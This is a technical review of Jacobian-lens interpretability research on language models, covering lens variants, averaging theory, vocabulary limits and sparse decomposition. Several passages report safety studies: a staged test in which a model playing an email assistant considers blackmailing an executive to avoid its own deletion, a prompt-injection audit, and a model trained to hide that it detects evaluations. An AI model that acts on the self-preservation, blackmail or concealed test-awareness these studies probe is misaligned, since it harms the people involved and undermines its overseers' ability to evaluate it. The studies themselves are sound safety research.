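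The rule that the concept must differ from the next token puts the tuned lens at a disadvantage by design. The rule is fair for finding intermediate steps, but it means the low score doesn't show that the tuned lens reads activations badly in general. Accepting a hit at any layer also favors a lens whose top words change with depth. The tuned lens tends to repeat its prediction of the output from layer to layer, so it has fewer distinct words that could match. Random hits are not a serious worry for small $k$. With 25 layers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a lens that ranked words at random would place a given word in its top ten at some layer on about one prompt in 400.

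A larger gap is that pass@$k$ penalizes only misses. A lens that listed "Mars" along with Venus, Saturn and several gods would score just as well, provided "Mars" ranked in the top $k$. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a lens that reads the model's intermediate step from one that lists words related to the topic, so evidence for that distinction has to come from the ablations. But the ablations involve the same single-token concepts, so they can't show what the lens fails to find.

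### Which details of the recipe matter

The averaged Jacobian can be computed in many ways, and Gurnee and colleagues tried the obvious alternatives on Sonnet 4.5. They ended the calculation at either the last layer or the next-to-last. In some versions they froze the attention patterns, so that a push could change the information moved between positions but not which positions the model attended to. They also separated the effect on the current position from the effect on later ones, and combined the results across prompts using either the mean or the median.

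The variants scored fairly close together. Ending at the next-to-last layer and taking the mean recovered concepts slightly better, and freezing attention could increase the effect of ablations. The recipe that recovered concepts better is the default, so if the researchers used these test sets to choose it, its reported scores are a little too favourable. The variants differ too little for that bias to explain the lead over the other lenses.

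The amount of text mattered even less. The J-lens beat the logit lens and the tuned lens when averaged over only 10 prompts, and using 1,000 brought modest improvements. Restricting the kind of text or leaving out positions followed by punctuation made no meaningful difference. Skipping the first few tokens of each passage made no meaningful difference on Sonnet 4.5 either, but it helped on GPT-2 small. There, the typical rank of the correct next token in early layers improved from 8,320 to 1,937 when the first 16 positions were skipped and to 408 when the first 32 were, which was still worse than the logit lens.

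Nanda drew a stronger conclusion from the same comparison of variants. He attributes most of the J-lens's gain to future tokens, because versions restricted to the present position only mildly outperformed the logit lens. His example of Michael Jordan fits this, since "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after the name but likely to appear later. He adds that, according to Gurnee and colleagues, the present-only lens still gives better readouts than the logit lens in earlier layers, though the scores may not reflect this because a concept counts if it is found at any layer.

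Shi-Qi Yan and colleagues provide a partial check in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. They built lenses for Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 200 passages and tested them on the same six kinds of task. Their score is based on the number of combinations of layer and position at which the intermediate concept is among the top ten words:

| Task | Full J-lens | Present position only | Later positions only |
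|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 4.70 | 4.72 | 4.20 |
| Multi-hop | 16.58 | 13.28 | 16.75 |
| Multilingual | 40.07 | 33.61 | 30.44 |
| Order of operations | 12.82 | 12.75 | 6.24 |
| Poetry | 19.54 | 18.84 | 16.91 |
| Typos | 14.40 | 16.11 | 10.78 |
| Average | 18.71 | 17.07 | 15.02 |

Multi-hop questions fit Nanda's reading, since the lens loses a fifth of its score without later positions and nothing without the present one. For arithmetic and typos, the pattern is reversed. On average, leaving out later positions lowers the score by about 9 per cent, and leaving out the present position lowers it by about 20 per cent. The comparison doesn't include the logit lens, so it can't measure how much of the gain comes from future tokens, but on this model the present position contributes more than Nanda's account suggests.

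Yan and colleagues also measured how strongly each position affects each later one, using the squared size of the Jacobian between them. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or to a close neighbour, and others involve a few positions that affect, or are affected by, much of the passage. Building the lens from only the strongest 10 to 20 per cent of pairs raised the average score from 18.71 to about 22, but keeping only the strongest 1 per cent lowered it to 16.45. Many of the effects in the standard average therefore seem to be noise for this purpose.

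The choice of target layer, where the calculation ends, matters a great deal in a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times. In an ordinary transformer, it hardly matters whether the target is the last layer or the one before. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a lens for the looped model Ouro that used the final state as its target and returned punctuation throughout the first three loops. The effect of a small change to the model's internal state faded from one loop to the next, so almost nothing from the early loops reached the target. When the researchers changed only the target and kept the same fitting code, they obtained lenses whose directions altered what the models said and how they answered. Using only the standard target would therefore have led to the false conclusion that Ouro's early loops held nothing that could be put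 into words. In Huginn, another looped model, the effect of a small change faded after about two passes whatever the target.

**The gradient rule.** Software computes the Jacobian by working backwards from the end of the model. The R-lens follows the same procedure but treats certain quantities as constants on the way back, including the denominator in each normalisation step and part of each non-linear function. It also halves the gradient where two branches are multiplied, because the ordinary derivative counts the product once through each branch. These changes are meant to stop errors from building up over many layers. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens found "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, and the J-lens found it at layer 14.

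The R-lens recovered more concepts than the J-lens in all but the smallest models tested, and the gap was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In nearly all the models, removing R-lens directions also reduced accuracy on 30 multi-hop questions more than removing J-lens directions did. These results are some evidence against the view that the J-lens works because it measures the model's true average response, since the R-lens's altered calculation no longer gives the model's derivative. Adding an R-lens vector isn't even guaranteed to promote its own word, because the expected change in the word's score is no longer a squared length and can be negative.

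### What averaging keeps

Averaging over contexts affects what the lens can find more than the choice of lens variant does. Suppose pushing along direction A raises a word's score by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half. The average effect is 0, so the lens cannot find direction A, despite its large effect in every context. The lens can find direction B, which raises the score by only 0.5 but does so in every context, giving an average of 0.5.

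Directions like A could be important. A model told that today is opposite day might represent the instruction "reverse the answer". A push along that direction would promote "cold" where the model would otherwise say "hot", and "hot" where it would otherwise say "cold". Averaged over enough texts, these effects would cancel out, leaving the direction with no associated word. The lens is therefore biased towards concepts that the model treats the same way wherever they occur, and against those whose effect depends on context.

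An average also doesn't show how common an effect is. If direction C raises the score by 50 in one context out of 100 and does nothing in the rest, its average is 0.5, the same as direction B's. Only direction B fits the description of a general disposition to say a word. The median distinguishes them, since it is 0.5 for B and 0 for C. Gurnee and colleagues got similar results with the median, which is reassuring, but they averaged over the positions within each prompt before taking the median across prompts. A strong effect confined to a few positions in every prompt would pass that check, and the measurements on Qwen3-8B suggest that such effects are common.

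The average also doesn't have to resemble any of the matrices that go into it. If one context transmits direction A with strength 4 and B with strength 0, and another does the opposite, the average transmits both with strength 2, which happens in neither context. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Mitchell Ostrow and colleagues tested for this by computing 768 Jacobians for each of four open models, from the middle layer to the last and one token ahead, using texts that included news, recipes, contracts and code. The strengths of the main channels in the average matrix differed from those in the individual ones. The J-lens therefore can't show how the model responds in a typical context.

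### A theory of the filter

Ostrow and colleagues explain which directions survive by splitting the strength of the average response into three factors. Let $K_{s,\tau}$ be the Jacobian in context $s$ from one position to the final vector $\tau$ tokens later, and let $x$ be a direction of length 1. The magnitude of the response is its average size:

$$a(x)=\mathbb{E}_{s,\tau}\,\lVert K_{s,\tau}\,x\rVert$$

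The lag coherence is the fraction of this size that remains after averaging over the distance $\tau$ within each context. It is 1 if a push has the same effect at every later position, and 0 if the effects cancel:

$$\rho_{\text{lag}}(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\lVert \mathbb{E}_{\tau} K_{s,\tau}\,x\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_{s,\tau}\,\lVert K_{s,\tau}\,x\rVert}$$

The context coherence is the fraction of the remainder that survives averaging over contexts:

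$$\rho_{\text{context}}(x)=\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{s,\tau} K_{s,\tau}\,x\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\lVert \mathbb{E}_{\tau} K_{s,\tau}\,x\rVert}$$

When one multiplies the three together, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, and what is left is the gain of the direction, the length of the averaged response:

$$\lVert J_\ell\,x\rVert \;=\; a(x)\,\rho_{\text{lag}}(x)\,\rho_{\text{context}}(x)$$

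Direction A in the example has magnitude 3, lag coherence 1 (if its effect is steady within each text) and context coherence 0, so its gain is 0. Direction B has magnitude 0.5 and both coherences equal to 1, so its gain is 0.5. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any network and can't be evidence for a workspace. Networks differ in which directions score highly. A direction can be coherent in this theory without being widespread. Direction C is rare but strong, and its context coherence is also 1 because its effects never conflict.

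Each channel of the averaged Jacobian has a gain, its strength $\sigma_i$, which helps determine how much the channel contributes to a J-lens vector. A direction whose effects cancel completely in the average has zero gain, so it contributes nothing to any word's vector.

None of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary along a direction. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with two directions, one with a steady effect and one whose effect changes sign between contexts and between tokens. Averaging keeps only the steady direction. If the activations have a variance of 1 along it and 99 along the other, the direction the lens selects explains 1 per cent of the variance. If the variances are swapped, the lens selects the same direction, which now explains 99 per cent. The theory is therefore compatible with a small J-space component, as Ostrow and colleagues say, but it is also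 compatible with a large one.

To check that the theory predicts what a trained network's lens finds, the researchers used a task whose underlying variables they could control. They generated tokens with a hidden Markov model, a random process whose visible tokens give clues to states that an observer can't see. It had three hidden states, each moving around a ring. A single token sometimes revealed all three positions and sometimes revealed nothing. A two-layer transformer learned to predict the next token about as well as possible, which required it to keep track of the hidden states between clues.

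They then varied one property at a time. To change the magnitude, they had the three states continue on their paths with probability 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95 at each step and otherwise jump to a random place. Clues about some states therefore stayed useful for longer than clues about others. To change the lag coherence, they made the states move zero, two or four places per token around a ring of eight. A clue about a still state means the same thing for every later token, while a clue about a state that moves four places points to opposite sides of the ring on alternate tokens. To change the context coherence, they added a key that sometimes reversed a clue's meaning.

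The theory predicts the order of the three states among the lens's strongest directions. For magnitude, the order was correct in every training run. For lag coherence, it was correct in every run at the first layer tested and in all but one at the second. The keyed version also gave the predicted order, but less cleanly. The state whose key reversed half its clues should in theory have had a context coherence of 0, but in the transformer it was much higher. Some lens directions also corresponded to the key itself, or to whether the token had revealed anything. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to convert context-dependent information into a form they can treat the same way in every context. If large models do this too, averaging would lose less than the example of direction A suggests.

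They also predicted how persistent a still state must be to overtake a moving one in the lens. The prediction matched the ideal calculation exactly and was off by up to about 0.07 in the transformer. All the evidence comes from small networks on an artificial task, a limitation they acknowledge. Their formula also starts at the next token, so it leaves out the present position, which contributed much of the lens's performance on Qwen3-8B.

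Ostrow and colleagues apply the theory more loosely to Claude. Gurnee and colleagues had asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, and the lens returned "orange". Ostrow and colleagues explain this result by saying that the fruit would be present at all positions and therefore coherent. But lag coherence concerns the later effects of one push, and a concept can be present throughout a sentence while its effects vary from word to word.

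**Lenses for other frequencies.** A plain average over later positions keeps steady effects and cancels alternating ones. Ostrow and colleagues generalise it by giving the effect $\tau$ tokens ahead a weight of $e^{-i\omega\tau}$. With $\omega=0$, every weight is 1, which gives the usual average. With $\omega=\pi$, the weights alternate between $1$ and $-1$, so the lens keeps effects that change sign with every token and cancels steady ones. In the toy networks, varying $\omega$ brought out whichever hidden state changed at the matching speed. The researchers suggest that such lenses could find fast-changing information such as syntax in language models, but they haven't tested this. If this works, changing the lens would yield a dictionary of grammatical directions instead of topics from the same model and activations.

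### The least-squares account

Yan and colleagues have a different explanation. They treat the J-lens as an approximation to the best linear prediction of the model's future final vectors. If $f(h)$ is the vector to predict from the activation $h$, the least-squares method gives the matrix $W^*=\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$. A result by the statistician Charles Stein links this to the average derivative. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the two are equal:

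$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_f(h)\big] \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

On this account, the averaged Jacobian would be the best linear fit over the whole distribution, apart from a constant term that the lens omits. That would justify multiplying the whole activation by it, even though a derivative describes only small changes.

Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian. Some coordinates have many extreme values, and a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. These outliers strongly affect a least-squares fit, whereas an average of derivatives gives the slope at an outlier the same weight as the slope at any other point. Yan and colleagues recognised this problem and derived a formula for the gap between the two, which grows as the distribution departs from Gaussian. In their measurements on Qwen3-8B, this gap and the error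 from treating a curved function as a straight line both shrank towards the output. They take this to explain why the lens fails in early layers. Both groups therefore agree that the equality is inexact, but they dispute whether it is close enough to explain the middle layers.

The argument has another gap, even if activations are Gaussian. The theorem applies to a function of $h$ alone, but the final vector also depends on activations at other positions, which are correlated with $h$. Suppose each activation is a single number, the final output is $h+z$, and the neighbouring value $z$ is usually about twice $h$. A least-squares prediction from $h$ alone has a slope of about 3, because $z$ tends to rise with $h$. The Jacobian with respect to $h$ is 1, because it holds $z$ fixed.

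The difference between forecasting and promoting also appears in the comparison of lenses. The J-lens predicts the next token worst of the three, although we would expect it to predict well if the averaged Jacobian were close to the best linear predictor. The tuned lens, which is trained for prediction, misses many of the concepts that the J-lens finds. This isn't a strict test, because the tuned lens predicts the next token and Yan's account concerns an average of future states. Still, the results fit better with the averaged Jacobian being a filter for consistent effects than with it being a forecast.

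### Selection and invention

A filter of this kind selects among effects the model already produces. An average can be non-zero only if the effect occurs in at least some contexts, so averaging can't give a direction an influence on "Mars" that the model's weights never produce. The different lenses don't contradict one another, because the same network can contain steady effects, alternating effects and effects that cancel from one text to the next, and each projection keeps some and discards others.

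A transformer carries each layer's vector forward and adds to it, so every direction has a direct path to the end of the model at its own position. This path is the same in every context, so averaging over contexts doesn't remove it. Untrained networks have it too. Averaging alone therefore can't separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.

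## How the vocabulary limits the concepts

The averaged Jacobian maps an activation to the end of the model, and the unembedding then scores the result against a fixed list of tokens. Developers build that list before training, usually by merging strings of characters that often occur together, so a word gets its own token if it was common enough in the text they used. The tokenizer splits "photosynthesis" into pieces, so in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues have a vector for "spider" but none for "photosynthesis", however well Claude understands the process.

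### Concepts without their own token

When an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 made-up search results, the lens returned "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". Readers who know the term "prompt injection" will combine those two words, but nothing in the list links them, and "injection" could equally belong with "poison".

The list also doesn't show how the model stores the concept. The model might add a direction for "prompt" to a direction for "injection", and the lens would then find both. It might instead use a separate direction for the attack, and the lens would then find either word only if its vector happened to overlap with that direction. If neither did, the lens would miss the concept, and the model would seem not to have detected the attack.

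Some concepts are spread over many more tokens. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned of an executive's affair and of his plan to shut the assistant down. Gurnee and colleagues collected 28 tokens expressing the idea that the situation was staged, to check whether the model recognised this. The tokens included "fake", "fictional", "dummy", "sham" and fragments such as "hypoth" and "simul". The readout would be much the same whether the model has a single direction for "this isn't real" that overlaps a little with all 28 vectors, or several related ideas.

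### Small numbers

Number words are harder to explain, because they have tokens. In the experiment with four categories of concept, Gurnee and colleagues used the same swap in prompts about different properties of a word's referent, such as the capital, language and continent of France. The model gave the answer that fitted the new word in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total successes across the four categories from 76 to 101 out of 192.

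The way a swap works partly explains the failures. It measures how much of the old word's vector the activation contains and replaces it with the same amount of the new word's vector. If the activation contains little of "four", the swap adds little of "five". The researchers suggest that the activation may contain little of "four" because the computation happens outside the workspace or because the number-word vectors miss the relevant directions, but which explanation is correct remains open.

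Their other experiments give some support to each. Number tokens clearly work in some tasks. When Sonnet 4.5 reported the length of a line of text, swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. In the problem "(4+17)*2+7", swapping the intermediate result 42 for 63 made the answer 70 much more likely. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, and the researchers concluded that the first addition happens outside the J-space.

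The vocabulary may instead explain the result for the last addition. Swapping the 7 made the expected new answer more likely, but not likely enough to replace 49. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may have merged "add 7" into a single operation, which has no token. Multiplying by two does have a token, "doubled", which appeared in the lens, and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70. If they are right, the lens missed the addition because English has no common word for adding seven.

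The choice of spelling may also be a simpler explanation for part of the problem. Tokenizers often have separate tokens for "four", "Four" and "4", each with its own vector. The failed swaps used number words, while the successful swap of line lengths used digits.

To decide between the explanations, researchers could find a direction for "four" without the lens. They could average the activations from many prompts about four things and subtract the average from prompts about other numbers, much as Gurnee and colleagues did for intermediate results such as 21. If swapping these averaged vectors changed the answers, the model would have a usable direction that the token's vector does not capture. That direction might still not belong to the workspace. If it does, the same vector should work for every kind of question and should also control which number the model reports having in mind. If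 each question needed its own vector, separate routines for small numbers would be more likely.

### Vectors for longer names

The Jacobian formula doesn't extend easily to phrases. The score of a phrase's second token depends on the model having already produced the first, so the calculation would have to include sampled text. Averaging the scores of a word's separate tokens doesn't solve the problem. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tried a different method they call the template lens.

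They began with about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude wrote short passages that led up to $w$ and stopped just before it. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged the activations at the last position, which gave a vector $\mu_w$ for each layer $\ell$. They then subtracted the average for the other words and corrected for how activations normally vary:

$$t_w(\ell) \;=\; (\Sigma_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}\big(\mu_w(\ell)-\mu(\ell)\big)$$

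Here $\Sigma_\ell$ is the covariance of the activations, and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. The correction gives less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot regardless of the next word. The result is the direction that best separates passages leading up to $w$ from the others. This direction would approximate an average derivative if activations were Gaussian, as the least-squares account of the J-lens assumes, but they aren't.

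On a question that required the model to think of photosynthesis, the J-lens found only "phot", while the template lens ranked the whole word near the top. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Replacing the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but swapping the vectors for "tch" and "beeth" did not.

The researchers also tested 126 questions, each involving an unspoken concept whose name was one to four tokens long. The J-lens did well on single-token names but much worse on longer ones, while the template lens did about equally well on all lengths. The same pattern appeared in 112 swaps. The model answered according to the swapped-in concept even when its name had several tokens, so the distinction between single-token and multi-token concepts seems to come from the tokenizer rather than the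 workspace.

The template lens also has weaknesses. Someone has to choose its list of words. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the model's answer too early. A few irrelevant words appear in many of its readouts, so the researchers filter them out. Even when the list included the word the model was about to say, that word was in the lens's top ten in the final layer only 67 per cent of the time.

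The oracle lens removes the need to list phrases in advance by training two more models. The first learns to turn any phrase into a vector similar to the phrase's template. The researchers then freeze that model and train the second, the oracle, to propose phrases for an activation. Training rewards the oracle when a sum of the phrases' vectors, with non-negative weights, reconstructs the activation well.

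The phrases explained an average of 31 per cent of the variance in Haiku 4.5's activations. This isn't comparable with the figure of under 10 per cent for the J-space, because the researchers first rescaled the activations so that every direction varied equally. They also didn't subtract the variance that random directions would explain, which they had done for the J-space.

In the staged email test, the J-lens found "black" at the sign-off of one email, and the oracle lens returned phrases such as "blackmail him by revealing". A phrase like this can express who does what to whom, which a list of single words can't. At the timestamp of an email about the system's deletion, the oracle produced "This would be equivalent to my own deletion", while the model's own continuations there were phrases like "2 hours ago". But the oracle writes the phrases itself, and its reward depends only on how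 well their vectors fit. A fluent sentence could fit because one of its words does, even if the model represents nothing so specific.

### Whether a growing vocabulary converges

Gurnee and colleagues believe that the J-space approximates a workspace that exists in the model whatever list of words one starts with. If so, J-spaces built from larger and larger vocabularies should approach something stable. To make this precise, they define a distance between two such spaces, $P$ and $Q$. Let the error $e_P(x)$ be how far an activation $x$ lies from the nearest point in $P$. The distance between the spaces is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between their errors over the activations that the model actually produces:

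$$\Delta(P,Q)^2=\operatorname{mean}_x\,\big|e_P(x)-e_Q(x)\big|^2$$

A one-sided version counts only the activations that $Q$ fits worse than $P$ does:

$$D(P\to Q)^2=\operatorname{mean}_x\,\max\big(e_Q(x)-e_P(x),\,0\big)^2$$

If $D$ is zero, $Q$ fits the model's activations at least as well as $P$, so by this measure $Q$ contains $P$.

The researchers are right that a growing vocabulary has a well-defined limit. With $k$ fixed, adding a vector can't increase the error for an activation, and the error can't fall below zero, so it must converge. But the same argument holds for a growing set of random vectors, so a limit exists whichever vectors are added. If the new vectors keep filling the gaps between the old ones, the error goes to zero everywhere and the limit is the whole residual stream. Convergence would be informative only if phrases improved the fit faster than random vectors did,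 and if the improvement stopped while much of each activation was still unexplained.

Two spaces can also differ greatly when the distance between them is small. Suppose every activation is a positive multiple of $(1,1)$, $P$ is the ray through $(1,0)$ and $Q$ is the ray through $(0,1)$. The two errors are always equal, so the distance is zero, even though the spaces share only the origin. If the rays had different labels, every activation would get one label under $P$ and another under $Q$.

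The problem is worse for dictionaries that capture little of each activation. Suppose two dictionaries each capture at most 10 per cent of an activation's squared length, roughly the J-space's share. Each error is then between $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.95$ and 1 times the activation's length, so their sizes can differ by at most about 5 per cent of that length, and even unrelated dictionaries would look close. A useful comparison would have to scale the distance by what random dictionaries achieve and check separately whether the labels agree, since a new vector can displace old ones from a decomposition.

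### English labels for other languages

When Sonnet 4.5 read a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "small", the lens returned the English words "big" and "bigger", the word "Chinese", and the Chinese answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". They take this to suggest that the model "thinks in English" in some sense and keeps track of the language it should answer in.

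Another possible explanation, from Nanda's commentary, is that the vectors for a word in two languages probably have much in common, but the English ones may be longer. A token's score depends on its vector's length as well as its direction. Suppose the English vector has length 1.2 and a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the activation, while the Chinese vector has length 1 and a similarity of 0.55. The English word scores 0.60 and the Chinese word 0.55 (times the activation's length), so English ranks higher although the Chinese vector points closer to the activation. Ranking tokens by cosine similarity would test this explanation. Nanda still thinks the paper's evidence, on balance, favours English as the model's default.

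The swap doesn't settle whether the model's representation of the concept belongs to a particular language. If the English and Chinese vectors share a component for the concept, exchanging the English vectors also exchanges that component. The Chinese answer would then change even if the representation were language-neutral.

Some of the paper's other results fit a representation shared across languages better than an English one. The researchers used the J-lens to examine transcoder features, which are learned units that imitate parts of the model's processing. One feature's input matched "water", "água" and "eau" together with common French words such as "avec", and its output matched "eau". The feature seems to combine a concept common to several languages with a sign that the text is French. Chinese words also appear in readouts of English text, such as the character for "fake" among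 the top tokens at the made-up search results, so longer English vectors can't be excluding all other languages.

Labels can also make different directions look the same. For each of 31 languages, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracts the direction that separates Qwen3-32B's normal behaviour as an assistant from its behaviour when it plays other characters. Cosine similarity to the English direction averaged 0.743 and fell to 0.378 for Swahili, whereas two separate extractions in English had a similarity of 0.969.

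Yet when Yoo and colleagues decomposed these directions into J-lens vectors, the first word chosen was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four more. Someone who saw only the labels would conclude that the model has nearly the same representation in almost every language. The differences between the directions had a small effect on behaviour. When Yoo and colleagues pushed the model away from its assistant role, it gave harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often with a language's own direction than with the English one.

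The labels for these directions in Qwen, a model from a Chinese company, were in both English and Chinese. The highest-ranked words were English nouns related to assistance, while the lowest-ranked words, at the role-playing end, were mostly Chinese literary terms. This fits Nanda's guess that Chinese models represent concepts in a mixture of the two languages.

### Choosing which words to count

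To measure a broad concept, researchers have to decide which tokens count as signs of it. Gurnee and colleagues built a score for whether Opus 4.6 recognises that it is being tested. They averaged the lens's log-probabilities for "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared this score with the output of another interpretability method, which uses a trained model to describe activations in sentences. A position that the other method had flagged scored higher than an unflagged one about 85 per cent of the time. Despite this agreement, both methods could be wrong about what the model recognises.

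In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) used the model's behaviour as the label instead. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They built 22 scores from the Jacobian lens, using lists of words about evaluation, words about real use and control words. Some scores used a single list, and others subtracted one list from another. The lens came from the model before this training, so it contained no information about what the symbol meant. None of the scores reliably predicted whether the symbol would appear.

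The choice of words may be part of the reason. When a system prompt told the model that it belonged to the family that uses the symbol §, it put § in 99.7 per cent of its answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but in only 5 per cent of its answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. It was mostly recognising exam questions. Words such as "fictional" and "simulation" suit a staged blackmail plot better than a quiz, so a list that works for one kind of test may fail for another. However, better words might not be enough, because Donnelly and colleagues also found ten linear probes unreliable, and these are directions fitted to examples without a word list.

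Hand-picked lists also make partial results hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when asked, which made it more honest even when it wasn't asked to reflect. On one honesty test, removing the vectors for 176 words about ethics and reflection undid most of the improvement. On another, removing the vectors for 63 words undid only part of it. They suggest that the rest may depend on workspace contents missing from the list, or on changes that the lens can't detect. Researchers can attribute almost any such shortfall to missing words unless they settle on the list before they see the results.

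### Near words and only words

The claim that only word-like content has the special role of a workspace is stronger than the claim that a model stores concepts in directions near those of their names.

The swaps with countries support the weaker claim, and the template lens extends it to names of several tokens. However, only a small part of a concept's representation lies near words. When Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activations that a request such as "Tell me about" a concept produced, the J-space component held 6 to 7 per cent of the resulting vector's variance, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.25. The evidence concerns this small part, which has a large effect on what the model reports. Word labels can also be useful between models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Comm*, used shared tokens as coordinates to pass information from one Qwen model to another,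 which raised success on a set of household tasks from 59.7 to 62.9 per cent.

There is much less evidence for the stronger claim. Having a name isn't enough to give content a special role. For example, a sentence in the past tense strongly changed Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of tense, yet "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. It is harder to test whether a name is necessary with these methods, because the concepts in the swap experiments all had names and the tasks ended in words. What remains after subtracting the J-space component may include content that has no name, but it also includes nameable content that the token vectors capture badly. In the early workspace layers, the SAE features most aligned with the lens affected the next layer more strongly than the J-lens vectors did. The researchers interpret this as a sign that single-token vectors only approximate the true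 directions.

Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the workspace contains more than they have found. They suggest that words might be special because a language model can act only by producing tokens, so holding intermediate results in a form close to the vocabulary saves work. On this view, a model that can also produce images might develop a visual part of its workspace. To find it, researchers would need a dictionary based on the model's effects on images, since the template and oracle lenses, like the J-lens, can return only words.

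## What the sparsity constraint contributes

The dictionary's vectors typically span the whole residual stream, even without a larger vocabulary. If there were no limit on the number of vectors in a sum, any vector would therefore belong to the J-space, whether it was an activation about spiders or a list of random numbers.

Even without negative weights, sums of dictionary vectors can reach every point in the residual stream if every direction has a positive inner product with at least one of those vectors. For 100,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, this condition is practically certain to hold. It could fail for J-lens vectors if they all lay in one half of the space, but only the limit of $k$ vectors per sum guarantees that the J-space is smaller than the residual stream.

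### How gradient pursuit builds a sum

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues find sparse sums with gradient pursuit, an algorithm from signal processing. They don't list its steps, but a standard non-negative version works like this:

1. Start with no vectors, so that the remainder $r$ is the whole activation.
2. Compute the inner product of every dictionary vector with $r$, and add the vector with the largest positive value to the active set.
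3. For each active vector $v_i$, compute $g_i=\langle v_i,r\rangle$, which shows how much the fit would improve if its weight rose. Change all the active weights in proportion to these numbers, with the step size that shrinks the remainder most: $\eta=\langle r,u\rangle/\lVert u\rVert^2$, where $u=\sum_i g_i v_i$.
4. Set any negative weight to zero and recompute $r$.
5. Repeat until the active set has $k$ vectors or no inner product is positive.

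Suppose a two-dimensional dictionary has three vectors of length 1, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, labeled "spider", "arachnid" and "scorpion". Their coordinates are $(1,0)$, $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(0,1)$. The activation $(1,1)$ has inner products of 1, 1.41 and 1 with them, so the algorithm selects "arachnid" with a weight of 1.41, which leaves no remainder. If the dictionary has no vector for "arachnid", the algorithm needs two vectors and describes the same activation as "spider" plus "scorpion". The description then contains two animals instead of one general concept, even though the model is the same.

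The algorithm is greedy, meaning it chooses the best next vector without checking whether a different start would have led to a better sum. For the activation $(2,1)$, it again selects "arachnid" first, with an inner product of 2.12 against 2 for "spider", which leaves $(0.5,-0.5)$. It then adds "spider" with a weight of 0.5, which leaves $(0,-0.5)$. The remainder isn't zero because the algorithm takes a step towards the best weights instead of solving for them exactly. With more steps, it would approach a perfect fit of 1 "spider" and 1.41 "arachnid". It can't reach another perfect fit, 2 "spider" and 1 "scorpion", once "arachnid" is in the active set.

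Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Claude when they used the decomposition to trace Sonnet 4.5's mental arithmetic. The group of vectors for 21 also included "twent", 26 and 29. They explain that while a concept is still forming, the algorithm can select a close but incorrect concept, then find the right one a few layers later.

The decomposition does have an advantage over the lens's ranked list, which often contains near-duplicates. Suppose an activation's inner products are 0.5 with the vector for "spider", 0.45 with "spiders" and 0.2 with "legs". The "spider" and "spiders" vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and "legs" is orthogonal to both. A ranked list puts "spiders" second. But after gradient pursuit subtracts the "spider" component, "spiders" has an inner product of $0.45-0.9\times0.5=0$ with the remainder, so the algorithm selects "legs" next.

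### Why negative weights matter

Negative weights would allow similar vectors to cancel. Suppose "spider" is $(1,0)$ and "spiders" is $(0.995,0.1)$, only about 6 degrees away. Then 10 times "spiders" minus 9.95 times "spider" gives $(0,1)$, which is at a right angle to "spider". The two vectors would perfectly fit an activation that is almost unrelated to spiders. With non-negative weights, the best fit is 0.1 times "spiders", which captures only 1 per cent of the activation's squared length.

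The equations in the appendix by Gurnee and colleagues use spans instead of cones, and this mismatch can therefore change an activation's distance from the J-space. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment, also describes the J-space in terms of "sparse linear combinations", without mentioning that negative weights are not allowed.

The two definitions give the same distance for an activation if the best fit from any $k$ vectors has no negative weights. Otherwise, the distance to the spans is smaller. In the dictionary with "spider", "arachnid" and "scorpion", the activation $(1,-1)$ equals "spider" minus "scorpion", so for $k=2$ its distance to the nearest span is 0. The nearest point in any cone is $(1,0)$, at a distance of 1.

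For two vectors of length 1, a short formula shows when this happens. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be their inner products with the activation, and let $\rho$ be their cosine similarity. Without a ban on negative weights, the best weight for the second vector is

$$\alpha_2=\frac{p_2-\rho\,p_1}{1-\rho^2}$$

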